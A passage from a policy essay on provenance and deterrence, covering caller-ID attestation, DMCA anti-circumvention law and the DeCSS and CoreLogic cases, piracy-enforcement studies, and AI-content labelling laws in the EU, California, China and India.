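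The authorities had identified the man responsible and he had admitted what he did, but the criminal case still failed because of how the offences were defined. A conviction for deception can be hard to get even when attribution is easy. The case against Lingo was simpler because it concerned a specific statement that Lingo had signed without verifying. The FCC didn't have to show that anyone at Lingo knew about the fake voice.

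### How much is an A worth?

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) gives the latest figures from hundreds of carriers that use the company's software. Only 54.8 per cent of calls arrived signed, though this was the highest share TransNexus has recorded. Robocalls, which are automated and can be lawful, made up 3.2 per cent of all calls.

| Attestation | What the carrier vouches for | Robocalls among calls with this grade |
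|---|---|---|
| A | The customer's identity and right to use the number | 1.6% |
| B | The customer's identity only | 3.8% |
| C | Neither | 7.8% |

A call graded A was half as likely as the average call to be a robocall, so the grade is of some use. But the ten carriers with the highest proportion of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71 per cent of those calls, when their grades ought to have been the lowest.

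Companies and trade groups gave the FCC more direct data on illegal calls. One firm found that 48 per cent of illegal calls carried an A. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. Some of these groups want stricter rules or sell verification services, but their results are consistent.

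Careless signing is concentrated among smaller carriers. In the first half of 2025, some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8 per cent of their calls from invalid numbers, which no customer could have had a right to use. Other carriers gave an A to 57 per cent of such calls. Smaller carriers also sign less. BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers* reports that 85 per cent of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5 per cent between smaller ones.

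The FCC concluded in May 2026 that many carriers were giving improper attestations and that this undermined trust in the whole framework. It names vague standards as the primary cause in one passage and dishonest carriers as the main driver in the next. Both probably contribute, because the technical standard lets each carrier decide what gives a customer a legitimate right to a number, and carriers earn money from the calls they accept. There is also evidence that some carriers give lower attestations than they should, to attract less scrutiny.

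The industry's own enforcement has been weak. The Governance Authority told FCC staff that it had never, on its own initiative, permanently withdrawn a carrier's permission to sign, except for unpaid fees or missing revenue data. It did act after FCC orders, and STI-GA's *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) attributes the removal and addition of many carriers that year to government action. As far as the FCC knows, the authority has never suspended or removed a certificate issuer.

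The FCC has proposed to write the three grades into its rules, prohibit carriers from wilfully giving false ones and make clear that a general promise like the one Lingo accepted is not verification. Carriers would have to collect and verify detailed information about the companies that send them calls. The Governance Authority would have to investigate misuse without waiting for a formal complaint. These were still proposals in May, but the FCC can already order carriers to stop accepting another carrier's calls. It did this to Digital Solutions in October, after the company failed to deal with suspected illegal robocalls and to correct its FCC certification (Keith, 2026, *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations*).

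Blocking has an advantage over a fine when the offender is a small company with few assets, which could close and reopen under another name without paying the fine. Blocking may also need relatively few targets. In one analysis submitted to the FCC, 25 carriers, out of more than 10,000 voice providers in the FCC's database, accounted for 80 per cent of the illegal calls.

### Liability for Content Credentials

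Signer liability could give companies that use Content Credentials a reason to check what they are able to check, roughly as it did in Lingo's case. Nikon could have tested whether any shooting function let its camera sign a picture containing material from elsewhere. A certificate issuer can examine a product before approving it, and a maker that learns of a flaw can stop its devices from signing. A regulator could ask whether the company had done these things without having to find whoever made a false picture or prove their intent.

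Liability would have to match what the signer can know. A phone carrier vouches for the caller's number, not for what the caller says, and a camera maker can't vouch for the scene in front of the lens. If the camera maker had to pay whenever somebody photographed a screen, it would probably stop offering signatures. C2PA's assurance levels rate a product's security, but viewers would also benefit from something like the carriers' grades, which distinguish what the signer has verified from what it has been told.

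Telephone carriers have to sign calls, but signing pictures is mostly voluntary, so makers can respond to liability by withdrawing. In the earlier example, 20 per cent of genuine pictures and 10 per cent of fakes carried credentials, and a picture with a valid credential had a 94.7 per cent chance of being genuine. If liability cut the share of fakes with forged credentials to 1 per cent, but makers' withdrawal cut the share of genuine pictures with credentials to 2 per cent, that chance would still be 94.7 per cent. Nine-tenths of the honest photographers who had credentials would also have lost them.

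The cheque rules would also be difficult to copy directly. A forged cheque has an amount written on it, and a court can usually divide the loss among a few parties. An insurer that pays a claim on a falsely signed photograph is in a similar position and could sensibly sue the camera maker or share the loss with it. But most of the damage from a false picture of a riot falls on people who never relied on the signature and couldn't measure their losses. In those cases, a regulator's fine or removal from the trust list is a more practical penalty than compensation.

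## What did the law add to digital locks on copyrighted works?

In the 1990s, film and record companies asked governments to punish people who broke the digital locks on films and songs or helped others to break them. The companies wanted these penalties because they couldn't expect a lock to hold once millions of people owned a copy.

The industry calls its locks digital rights management, or DRM. A publisher usually encrypts the work and supplies the decryption keys only to approved players, which enforce the publisher's rules, such as a ban on copying. The locks are vulnerable because a customer's own machine must hold the keys to play the film he has bought. Google has much the same problem when it puts signing keys in a phone whose owner may be the attacker.

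### The bans and their penalties

Governments agreed on the basic rules in 1996, in a treaty negotiated through the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. Article 11 of the treaty requires legal remedies against people who circumvent "effective technological measures" on copyrighted works. Article 12 requires remedies against people who remove information identifying a work, its author or its owner.

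The United States carried out both duties through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which added sections 1201 to 1204 to its copyright law. The sections, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, treat breaking a lock, supplying tools to break one, and tampering with copyright information as separate violations.

| Conduct | State of mind required | Damages without proof of loss |
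|---|---|---|
| Breaking a lock that controls access | None specified, but a court may reduce damages for an innocent violation | $200 to $2,500 per act |
| Supplying a tool for breaking locks | None specified for a tool designed mainly for that purpose | $200 to $2,500 per device or offer |
| Removing copyright information | Intentional removal, and reason to know that it will aid infringement | $2,500 to $25,000 per violation |
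| Supplying false copyright information | Knowledge that it is false, and intent to aid infringement | $2,500 to $25,000 per violation |

Anyone who violates these rules wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain also commits a crime. A first offence can bring a $500,000 fine and five years in prison, and a later offence can bring a $1 million fine and ten years.

Section 1201 bans a tool if it was designed mainly to break locks, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller knowingly markets it for breaking them. The ban covers tools for breaking locks that control access and locks that only prevent copying. Section 1201 doesn't ban the act of breaking a copying lock, since ordinary copyright law already covers unlawful copying.

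Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt people who need to break an access lock for a lawful use. The next round is due in 2027, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). But these exemptions don't cover tools, so even if a film teacher may lawfully copy a clip, it might be illegal for anyone to sell her the program to do it.

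The rules on locks probably don't protect provenance marks. A watermark or manifest doesn't stop anyone from opening or copying a file, so it doesn't control access or limit copying in the sense the DMCA requires. If the rules did cover these marks, it would be easy to bring a case against an app advertised for removing AI watermarks.

### What happened to the DVD lock?

Film studios began selling DVDs in 1997 with an encryption system called the Content Scramble System (CSS). The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, described how it worked in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Without the player keys and the decryption method, the film on a disc was unreadable. DVD player manufacturers paid a fee for the keys and promised to keep them confidential. They also had to stop their players from sending the protected data to a computer's hard drive.

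In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online took apart a licensed software DVD player and extracted its keys. He seems to have wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, an operating system that then had no licensed player. Their program, DeCSS, turned a disc into an ordinary file with virtually no loss of quality. Hundreds of websites soon carried it.

Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, ran one of the sites that posted DeCSS. The studios had written to many sites demanding that they remove the program, but some refused. In January 2000, eight studios sued Corley. A preliminary injunction made him take DeCSS down. He then linked to other sites that had it and urged more people to post it.

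Under the DMCA, a lock is "effective" if it ordinarily requires a key or process authorised by the copyright owner, however weak it turns out to be. Judge Lewis Kaplan therefore rejected Corley's argument that CSS was not effective because a teenager had broken it so easily. A law against forging provenance marks could likewise rule out the defence that a mark was easy to forge.

In August 2000, Kaplan issued a permanent injunction that barred Corley from posting DeCSS and from knowingly linking to it in order to spread it. The appeals court upheld both bans. It accepted that computer code is speech, which the US Constitution protects, but reasoned that the injunction targeted what the program did, not the ideas it conveyed.

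The injunction stopped a popular site from distributing DeCSS, but it couldn't recall the copies other people had. Kaplan acknowledged this, but he worried that refusing to act would reward defendants for persuading others to break the law with them, and he hoped the decision would put other people on notice. But Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice in 2003. DeCSS stayed online, and nobody could change the keys on discs already sold.

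### Can one break serve everyone?

In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, gave a general reason to expect this result. They used "the darknet" to mean all the ways people share copied works, from discs passed between friends to file-sharing networks. They assumed that some users of any popular work will obtain it in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link them. Under these assumptions, one person who breaks a lock can supply everyone else.

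A simple formula shows why deterrence has trouble preventing this. If each of n customers independently has a small chance q of breaking the lock and sharing the result, the chance that at least one of them does is

P(leak) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose a film has five million customers and q is one in a million. A leak is then 99.3 per cent likely. If a penalty deterred nine out of ten would-be leakers, the chance would fall to 39 per cent. For a film with 50 million customers, it would be 99.3 per cent even with the penalty. These invented figures assume that the penalty reaches every country where the film is sold.

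Deterring nine-tenths of the people who can break the lock on a digital film may not reduce the supply of copies at all, whereas deterring nine-tenths of banknote counterfeiters would remove about nine-tenths of the fakes if each counterfeiter made a similar number.

When someone breaks a digital lock on a film, both the unlocked film and the method of unlocking it can spread. CSS was particularly weak because what someone learned from one player could unlock other people's discs. A better design would confine the method to a single device, but it couldn't stop the unlocked film from circulating. Likewise, once someone has stripped the watermark from a fake photograph, a better design couldn't stop the unmarked copy from circulating.

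Biddle and colleagues still saw some use for the law. Legal threats had quickly closed the central websites that offered music files. Napster left the songs on its users' computers but kept a central index, and it lost users as courts forced it to block more songs. Gnutella had no central index, but a tiny fraction of its users supplied most of the files, so copyright owners had a manageable number of people to pursue.

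If enforcement limited sharing to isolated groups of friends, even a weak lock could be very effective, since each group would have to break it separately. Biddle and colleagues doubted that groups would stay isolated, because people belong to several at once.

They were more pessimistic about a proposal in Congress to require watermark detectors in computers and players. Users could replace detection software, and a secret built into millions of hardware detectors wouldn't stay secret for long. The DMCA had imposed a similar duty on analogue video recorders, which had to respond to a copy-control signal by refusing to record or spoiling the picture. But the DMCA didn't require digital devices to respond to any particular lock, and Congress never passed the watermark bill.

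A watermark that identifies the buyer of each copy seemed to have fewer technical problems. The seller can keep the detector secret, so a buyer who tries to remove the mark can't be sure he has succeeded. That doubt might deter him from sharing the film even if the watermark is imperfect. Several buyers could still combine their copies to blur the marks, and Biddle and colleagues expected the evidence to be hard to use in court.

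### Suing the people who make the tools

The studios had more success against companies that sold copying software openly. In February 2004, a federal judge barred 321 Studios from making or distributing its DVD-copying programs (DWT, *U.S. District Court Enjoins 321 Studios from Manufacturing or Distributing DVD Copying*, 2004). The company closed later that year.

RealNetworks tried again in September 2008 with RealDVD, which copied discs onto a computer. A court stopped sales after four days, when about 2,700 people had bought it. According to Fritz (2010), in *RealDVD copying software dies in $4.5-million settlement*, the company eventually paid the studios $4.5 million, or about $1,670 per buyer. The law had kept a convenient product from cautious customers, but free, illegal copying programs remained plentiful online for anyone willing to look.

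Nintendo has since used the same law against people who make it possible to play copied games. One group, Team Xecuter, sold devices that defeated the locks on Nintendo's Switch console. Gary Bowser, a member of the group, pleaded guilty, and in February 2022 a US court sentenced him to 40 months in prison. He also owed Nintendo $14.5 million from the criminal and civil cases, far more than he was ever likely to pay.

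In February 2024 Nintendo sued the company behind Yuzu, a program that imitated the Switch console on an ordinary computer. Nintendo alleged that people had downloaded a new Zelda game more than a million times before its release. Within about a week, Yuzu's makers agreed to pay $2.4 million and stop working on the program. Other people soon republished its open-source code under new names. In May the software-sharing site GitHub removed more than 8,000 copies at Nintendo's request.

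Code for breaking locks evidently still spreads as Biddle and colleagues predicted. But a program like Yuzu needs regular work to run new games well, so losing its developers does more lasting damage than it would have done to DeCSS, a finished tool for a lock that couldn't change. A tool for removing watermarks may be similarly vulnerable if AI companies keep changing their watermarks. A tool for forging signatures on an old phone with an unrepairable flaw would need much less upkeep.

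### Removing a name from a photograph

Section 1202 is the closest established equivalent in American law to a ban on removing provenance marks. It protects "copyright management information", which includes a work's title, its author's name, the terms for using it, and numbers or links that refer to these details. A manifest that names Alice as the photographer would probably qualify, and so might a watermark that links to that manifest. The definition excludes personal information about a user of the work, so it might not cover a watermark that identifies a buyer.

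A claimant must meet two knowledge requirements. A person who removes the information must do so intentionally, while a person who distributes a stripped copy must know that somebody removed the information without authority. Either person must also know that doing so will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement or, in a civil case, have reasonable grounds to know it.

The first draft of the WIPO treaty would have banned any knowing, unauthorised removal. The link to an infringing purpose was added because delegates asked for it. That link became important when two real estate photographers, Robert Stevens and Steven Vandel, sued CoreLogic, whose software managed property listings. The software shrank uploaded photographs so that web pages would load faster, and the smaller copies lost some metadata that the software's standard components couldn't read.

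In *Stevens v. CoreLogic*, Judge Berzon (2018) wrote for the federal appeals court in California that the photographers needed evidence that infringement was likely to result, such as an established pattern of people exploiting the missing information. A general possibility that someone might now copy their pictures undetected was not enough. An amended version of the opinion clarified that the company could be liable if it had reasonable grounds to know the likely effect, even if it didn't actually know.

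The photographers had no such evidence. Neither had ever used metadata to find an infringer, and Vandel had learned of two unauthorised uses only because an estate agent recognised the pictures. The court added that anyone determined to steal a photograph could strip the metadata themselves.

This reading would probably protect the platform that dropped the manifest from Alice's photograph. Such stripping was common. In a 2015 test of 15 social media sites, seven, including Facebook and Instagram, didn't preserve camera metadata. Without the second knowledge requirement, routine resizing could ruin a company, because stripping a thousand photographs could cost it $2.5 million at the minimum of $2,500 per violation.

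CoreLogic won, but within a few months of receiving the complaint it had already modified its software to preserve the metadata that cameras record. The photographers said the software still removed captions and other details added by hand. The change was apparently manageable, but CoreLogic did not make it until it faced a claim for damages. This is only one case, but it suggests that the threat of liability can make an intermediary preserve marks even when the claim is weak.

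### Does section 1202 protect marks on AI output?

Courts have struggled to draw consistent boundaries around what section 1202 covers, according to Truskowski (2022), and lawsuits against AI companies have added to the uncertainty. In one, programmers complained that GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding assistant, reproduced their code without the names and licence terms attached to it. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed these claims in June 2024 because the programmers hadn't plausibly alleged that Copilot produced identical copies (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub*, 2024). They hadn't identified a single example, according to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*.

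In February 2026, the programmers asked the appeals court to revive the claim (Eslinger, 2026). The court must decide whether section 1202 requires identical copies, and a case tracker still listed no decision in May. Requiring identical copies would seriously limit the section's use for images, because the most effective attacks on watermarks redraw the picture and so never produce an identical copy.

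Courts in other AI cases have reached different results on different issues. In November 2024, one New York judge dismissed a claim by the news site Raw Story against OpenAI because it hadn't shown a concrete injury, while another allowed part of a similar claim by The Intercept to continue. In June 2025, a California judge rejected a section 1202 claim by authors against Meta. He had already found, on the evidence before him, that Meta's use of their books to train AI was lawful, so removing the copyright information couldn't have concealed an infringement.

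The same reasoning leaves a large gap in protection for Content Credentials on AI-generated pictures. A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright requires a human author. Copying a picture that has no human author therefore infringes no copyright in it, and removing its manifest can't help anyone infringe one, so Section 1202 almost certainly doesn't protect the manifest. Section 1202 might apply if a person contributed enough to own part of the picture, or if the picture copied somebody else's protected work.

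Even if copyright covers a fake, a deceiver who owns the rights can authorise himself to remove the mark. If he instead adds a false camera record, he breaks section 1202 only if he intends to aid infringement, and deceiving voters or an insurer isn't infringement. Legislators who want to protect marks because they inform the public need a different test, so newer proposals to ban removal go beyond copyright.

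### Which enforcement changed behaviour?

Economists have measured several attempts to reduce copying, but they have mostly studied people who download works, not those who break the locks. In April 2009 a new Swedish law allowed copyright owners to ask a court for the identity of the person behind an internet address. Adermon and Liang, in *Piracy and Music Sales* (2014), compared Sweden with Norway and Finland before and after the change. They estimated that the law reduced internet traffic by 16 per cent and increased music sales by 36 per cent in the first six months.

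The effects almost disappeared after that, probably because the authorities and copyright owners rarely enforced the law. People seem to have reacted to the publicity and then learned that the risk was small. The convictions of the founders of The Pirate Bay, a Swedish file-sharing site, in the same month may also have added to the initial fear.

France tried a system of warnings, known as HADOPI after the agency that ran it, under which a person who ignored repeated warnings could lose internet access. In a 2014 study, Danaher, Smith and colleagues compared music sales on Apple's iTunes in France with those in five other European countries. They found that as public awareness of the law increased, French song sales rose by 22.5 per cent and album sales by 25 per cent relative to the other countries. The rise began in spring 2009, more than a year before the agency sent its first warning,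 and was larger for heavily pirated kinds of music.

This effect lasted longer than the one in Sweden, since the data ran until May 2011, but that doesn't show that the warnings themselves caused it. A study of French internet users by Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014) found no substantial deterrent effect. Some of the better-informed users had moved from the networks the agency monitored to other sources. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right if the law frightened casual downloaders into buying more while experienced ones changed their methods.

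Blocking websites worked by making copying less convenient, without relying on fear of punishment. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) studied three sets of court-ordered blocks by British internet providers, comparing heavier users of the blocked sites with people who used them less or not at all. When the providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, people moved to other pirate sites and legal viewing didn't increase. When they blocked 53 sites in 2014, copying fell and the use of paid viewing services rose by 7 to 12 per cent among those affected. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 had similar results. Blocking seems to have worked only when it closed enough of the alternatives at once.

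A lock can also be valuable before anyone breaks it. Volckmann, in *Revenue Effects of Denuvo Digital Rights Management on PC Video Games* (2024), studied 86 games protected by Denuvo, a commercial lock, between 2014 and 2022. He compared games whose locks failed at different times and estimated that an immediate break reduced total revenue by about 20 per cent, while a break after 12 weeks, by which time most sales had taken place, had almost no effect. The study is stronger evidence for Denuvo than for the DMCA, since nobody has measured how much sooner the locks would have been broken without the law.

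Delay is less useful for a mark meant to expose a fake. Games companies gain time while people try to break the lock on a released game, but a deceiver can remove a watermark privately before publishing the picture.

Locks can also drive away honest customers. The four major record companies stopped using DRM on music downloads at different times between 2007 and 2009. Zhang's *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (2018) used these staggered changes to compare sales of 5,864 albums before and after. Removing DRM increased digital sales by about 10 per cent on average and by about 30 per cent for less popular albums, but had no clear effect on bestsellers. Biddle and colleagues had predicted that sellers might earn more by competing with illegal copies on convenience than by adding security.

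The clearest lasting changes came from companies with a business to protect. RealNetworks withdrew its product, CoreLogic repaired its software, and British internet providers obeyed the blocking orders. Ordinary users also responded, but in Sweden the change lasted only until they realised the risk was low. None of the studies measured whether penalties deter the small number of people who break locks and share the results, even though a few such people are enough to supply everyone else.

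## What do AI disclosure laws require, and whom do they punish?

American copyright law protects a mark only when removing it would help somebody infringe, so governments that want people to recognise AI-generated content have had to write new rules. Most of these rules put the main duties on companies that supply AI systems. Some also cover platforms, and a few cover people who remove marks.

Suppose Leo dislikes his town's mayor and uses a commercial video generator to make a realistic clip of her taking a bribe. The generator attaches a manifest and adds a watermark. Leo uses an app advertised for removing AI marks to strip both, then posts the clip from his personal account on a large social network. Nobody pays him. The mayor could probably sue him for defamation whether or not the clip had ever carried a mark. The disclosure laws matter here only if they add a penalty for Leo, the AI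 company, the app's maker or the network.

The table compares five sets of rules in force and two bills in the US Congress.

| Rules | Who must act | Main duties | Is removal banned? | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI providers and professional deployers | Mark AI output; label deepfakes and some text | No | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems |
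| California AI Transparency Act | Large AI providers, then platforms, model hosts and device makers | Embed marks and offer a detector; later, display and preserve marks | Only for large platforms that do it knowingly | $5,000 per violation per day | 2 August 2026; January 2027; January 2028 |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms, app stores and users | Add visible labels and metadata; declare AI content | Yes, for everyone, if malicious | Set by other laws | 1 September 2025 |
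| India's 2026 rules | AI services and platforms | Label synthetic media; obtain and check users' declarations | AI services may not allow it | Loss of immunity for users' content | 20 February 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI businesses | Tell users about AI and label its output | No | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 22 January 2026 |
| COPIED Act (US bill) | AI toolmakers, platforms and others | Support and protect provenance information | Yes, for deception in commerce; broader for platforms | Consumer-protection penalties and damages | Not law |
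| AI Labeling Act of 2026 (US bill) | AI providers, platforms and others | Label and mark AI content; display marks | For platforms; others may not sell removal tools or profit from stripped content | $25,000 per violation for fraud and tools, tripled for repeat offenders | Not law |

### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark the images, video, audio and text their systems generate in a machine-readable form, and to make the output detectable as AI-made. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Regulators must also take account of cost and the state of the art. A provider whose watermark can be defeated by Leo's app therefore hasn't necessarily broken the law.

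Deployers have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes. The European Commission defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Disclosure can be less obtrusive for satirical and artistic works.

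Leo has no such duty. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. One example is an individual who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but a regulator is unlikely to contradict the Commission's own example by pursuing Leo.

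If a rival candidate had paid Leo as a consultant, he would probably have had to label the clip. Under the guidelines, an activity is professional if a person regularly gains an economic benefit from it, so the labelling duty could also cover someone who earns a steady income from fake videos. An employer is responsible for a deepfake that an employee makes on its instructions, and the employee is not a separate deployer.

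The social network is not a deployer either, because it only distributes what Leo made. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks, but the AI Act doesn't penalise them for failing to do so. Other EU laws, such as the Digital Services Act, may impose duties on them.

If the app uses generative AI to redraw each frame, it would be a system that manipulates video, and its output might need a new mark. But the app's maker could plausibly claim Article 50's exemption for systems that don't substantially alter the material they receive or its meaning, because a good watermark remover changes almost nothing a viewer would notice. The AI company has complied with Article 50, so quite possibly nobody in Leo's case has broken it.

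### How large are the European fines?

A provider or deployer that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Small and medium-sized businesses are subject to the lower figure. An amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, extended this lower limit to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

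This makes the penalty for a self-employed deceiver small. If Leo were a freelance consultant with an annual turnover of €100,000, and the regulator treated him as a small business, his maximum fine would be €3,000. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of punishment, as in the earlier insurance example, that fine would add €3 to his expected penalty.

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these duties, and anyone can complain to them. The AI Office, part of the Commission, alone supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Omnibus empowered it to demand information, inspect premises and impose fines, with exceptions for some regulated products and public authorities.

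The rules apply to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. A consultant in Texas who posts a deepfake on the open internet may have to label it, even if he didn't aim it at Europeans. The guidelines exclude cases where the content reaches Europe through channels he could not foresee or control.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission had wanted to give them until February 2027 and the European Parliament only until November 2026. The grace period covered only marking, so professional deployers have had to label new deepfakes since August, regardless of when the generator came to market. Images, audio and video generated before 2 August need no mark or label. For text on matters of public interest, the cutoff applies to the date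 of publication instead.

Free and open-source AI systems are not exempt from Article 50. But the guidelines treat a model as a component rather than a finished system, so a developer that releases only a model has no marking duty under Article 50. If Leo had downloaded such a model and run it at home, there might have been no mark to strip and no company in breach. The Commission still encourages model developers to build in marking, which would help businesses that use the model.

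### What does the Code of Practice add?

Article 50 doesn't specify which techniques a provider should use. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) fills in much of the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 June. According to the law firm MLGTS, the Commission approved the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance in an opinion on 8 July, and the AI Board, where the member states sit, did the same in its own assessment on 9 July.

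The Code is based on the assumption that no single marking technique is currently good enough. Providers that sign it must normally mark images, audio and video with both a watermark and digitally signed metadata recording that AI generated or altered the file. A C2PA manifest could serve as this metadata. A provider could use a single technique if it proved to regulators that the technique worked at least as well.

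Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Signatories must add one to any passage longer than 200 tokens (words or fragments of words), even though the watermark may be unreliable. They may also log their output or store fingerprints of it, but they can't rely on these alone. Some products that keep their output in a closed environment also need only one layer of marking.

Signatories must provide a way to detect their marks, normally free and open to the public. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users can charge heavy users if detection is expensive, but it can never charge regulators, the police, journalists or researchers. Signatories may limit access to text detectors to verified experts because the detectors make errors.

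The detection rules require that anyone who checks a file be able to download a signed result containing the time and a hash of the file. This result could help in a dispute. If a journalist had checked Leo's clip before he stripped its AI mark, she could later prove that this exact file had carried the mark. She would still need other evidence to connect the file to Leo.

The Code also contains the closest thing Europe has to a ban on removing marks. Signatories' terms of use or documentation must forbid people from deliberately removing or tampering with metadata marks. Leo would break those terms, and the AI company could close his account, but he would owe no fine under the AI Act. The clause doesn't mention watermarks. Providers of open-source systems need only advise users to leave the metadata in place.

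Signatories also promise to keep, as far as they can, the metadata in files that users upload for editing, and not to supply or promote tools for defeating AI marks. The maker of Leo's app presumably hasn't signed, so these promises don't bind it.

Deployers can sign a separate section of the Code. It requires an icon or label that people will notice under normal conditions (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). News organisations can use their existing editorial procedures to claim the exemption for reviewed text.

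### Who has signed the Code?

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission's list (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. The deployers include Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania.

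Adobe, Amazon, Midjourney and xAI aren't on the list. They still have to obey Article 50 wherever it applies, so their absence doesn't show that they are failing to mark their output.

Signing the Code gives a company a more predictable relationship with regulators, who will focus on whether it complies. They may also count its efforts in its favour when setting a fine. A company that hasn't signed can expect more requests for information and has to justify its own methods, for example by comparing them with the Code measure by measure. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) warns that signing is not a safe harbour, because regulators can still investigate what a signatory does.

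According to Faegre Drinker, the Code's signatories have until 2 February 2027, after the grace period ends, to set up a way for different companies' watermark detectors to work together. Until then, a person with a clip of unknown origin may have to try one company's detector after another.

### California

California's AI Transparency Act began to apply on the same day as Article 50. The state's legislators passed the act in 2024. In October 2025, they postponed its start from January to August 2026 and added duties for device makers, platforms, and websites that host AI models.

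Since August, the Act has covered providers whose generators have more than a million monthly users or visitors. They must add a hidden mark to images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. The hidden mark must convey the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier.

Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, point out that a watermark may not have room for this much information. The problem is less serious for pictures, because the Act lets the mark link to a permanent web page with the details. They also note that the mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only as far as is technically feasible.

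Under the Act, a provider that licenses its generator to other companies must require them by contract to preserve the generator's ability to add marks. If the provider learns that a customer has disabled this ability, it must withdraw the licence within 96 hours, and the customer must stop using the system. This should discourage businesses from selling unmarked versions of well-known generators, but it does much less about copies that people have already downloaded.

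From 1 January 2027, social networks, search engines and similar platforms with more than two million monthly users must check files for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards. They must tell users when the data indicate that a file came from AI or a camera, and they must not knowingly strip the data if they can technically avoid it. Websites that host AI models for download also must not knowingly offer a generator that doesn't add the required marks. That rule could affect open-weight models more than any duty on their makers, because most people download these models from a few large hosts.

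Makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices must ensure that those first produced for sale in California from 2028 attach a signed capture record by default, as far as this is feasible under widely adopted standards. The owner can turn this off. The Act therefore covers genuine pictures as well as AI-generated ones, whereas Article 50 covers only AI output.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. A provider that failed to meet one requirement for a year would owe about $1.8 million if a court counted one violation per day. For a company with billions in revenue, this is small compared with the possible European fine.

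Leo would owe no penalty. The Act doesn't require ordinary users to mark content, and it doesn't forbid them to remove marks or supply apps that remove them. His network would have no provenance data left to display, so even after January it wouldn't be in breach merely for showing the clip. If Leo had posted the marked version and the network had knowingly stripped the mark, the network could be liable from January.

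### China, India and South Korea

Leo would be in much more trouble in China. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which four government agencies issued in March 2025, took effect on 1 September that year. They require AI services to add visible or audible labels where people might be misled, and to record in the file's metadata that the content is synthetic and which service produced it. A watermark is optional.

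People who publish AI-generated content must declare it. No person or organisation may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a required label, or supply tools that help others do so. These bans would cover Leo and the maker of his app if the authorities considered their conduct malicious, a word the measures don't define. The ban on forgery also covers someone who puts an AI label on a genuine video to discredit it.

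Chinese platforms have to check uploads for the metadata. If it is present, they label the content as AI-generated. If it is missing but the user declares the content synthetic, they label it as possibly AI-generated. When there is neither metadata nor a declaration, the platform must add a "suspected" label if it finds a visible AI label or other signs of generation. Leo's clip might still go unlabeled if the app had removed every sign the platform looked for.

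A user can also ask an AI service for content without the visible label. The service may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but it must keep records of the transaction for at least six months. Although viewers lose a warning, the records can help authorities trace whoever asked for the unlabelled copy. The risk of being traced could deter a deceiver more than a label he can crop out.

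The measures set no fines. They leave punishment to the agencies responsible for the internet, telecommunications, policing and broadcasting, under other laws and regulations. Leo's likely penalty therefore depends on what else he has done and which agency takes the case.

India relies more heavily on platforms. Its final rules on synthetic media, published on 10 February 2026 as an amendment to its rules for online intermediaries, took effect ten days later. They cover realistic synthetic images, audio and video, with exceptions for routine editing. Services that create such content must label it prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. The government dropped an earlier draft's requirement that the label cover at least a tenth of the picture.

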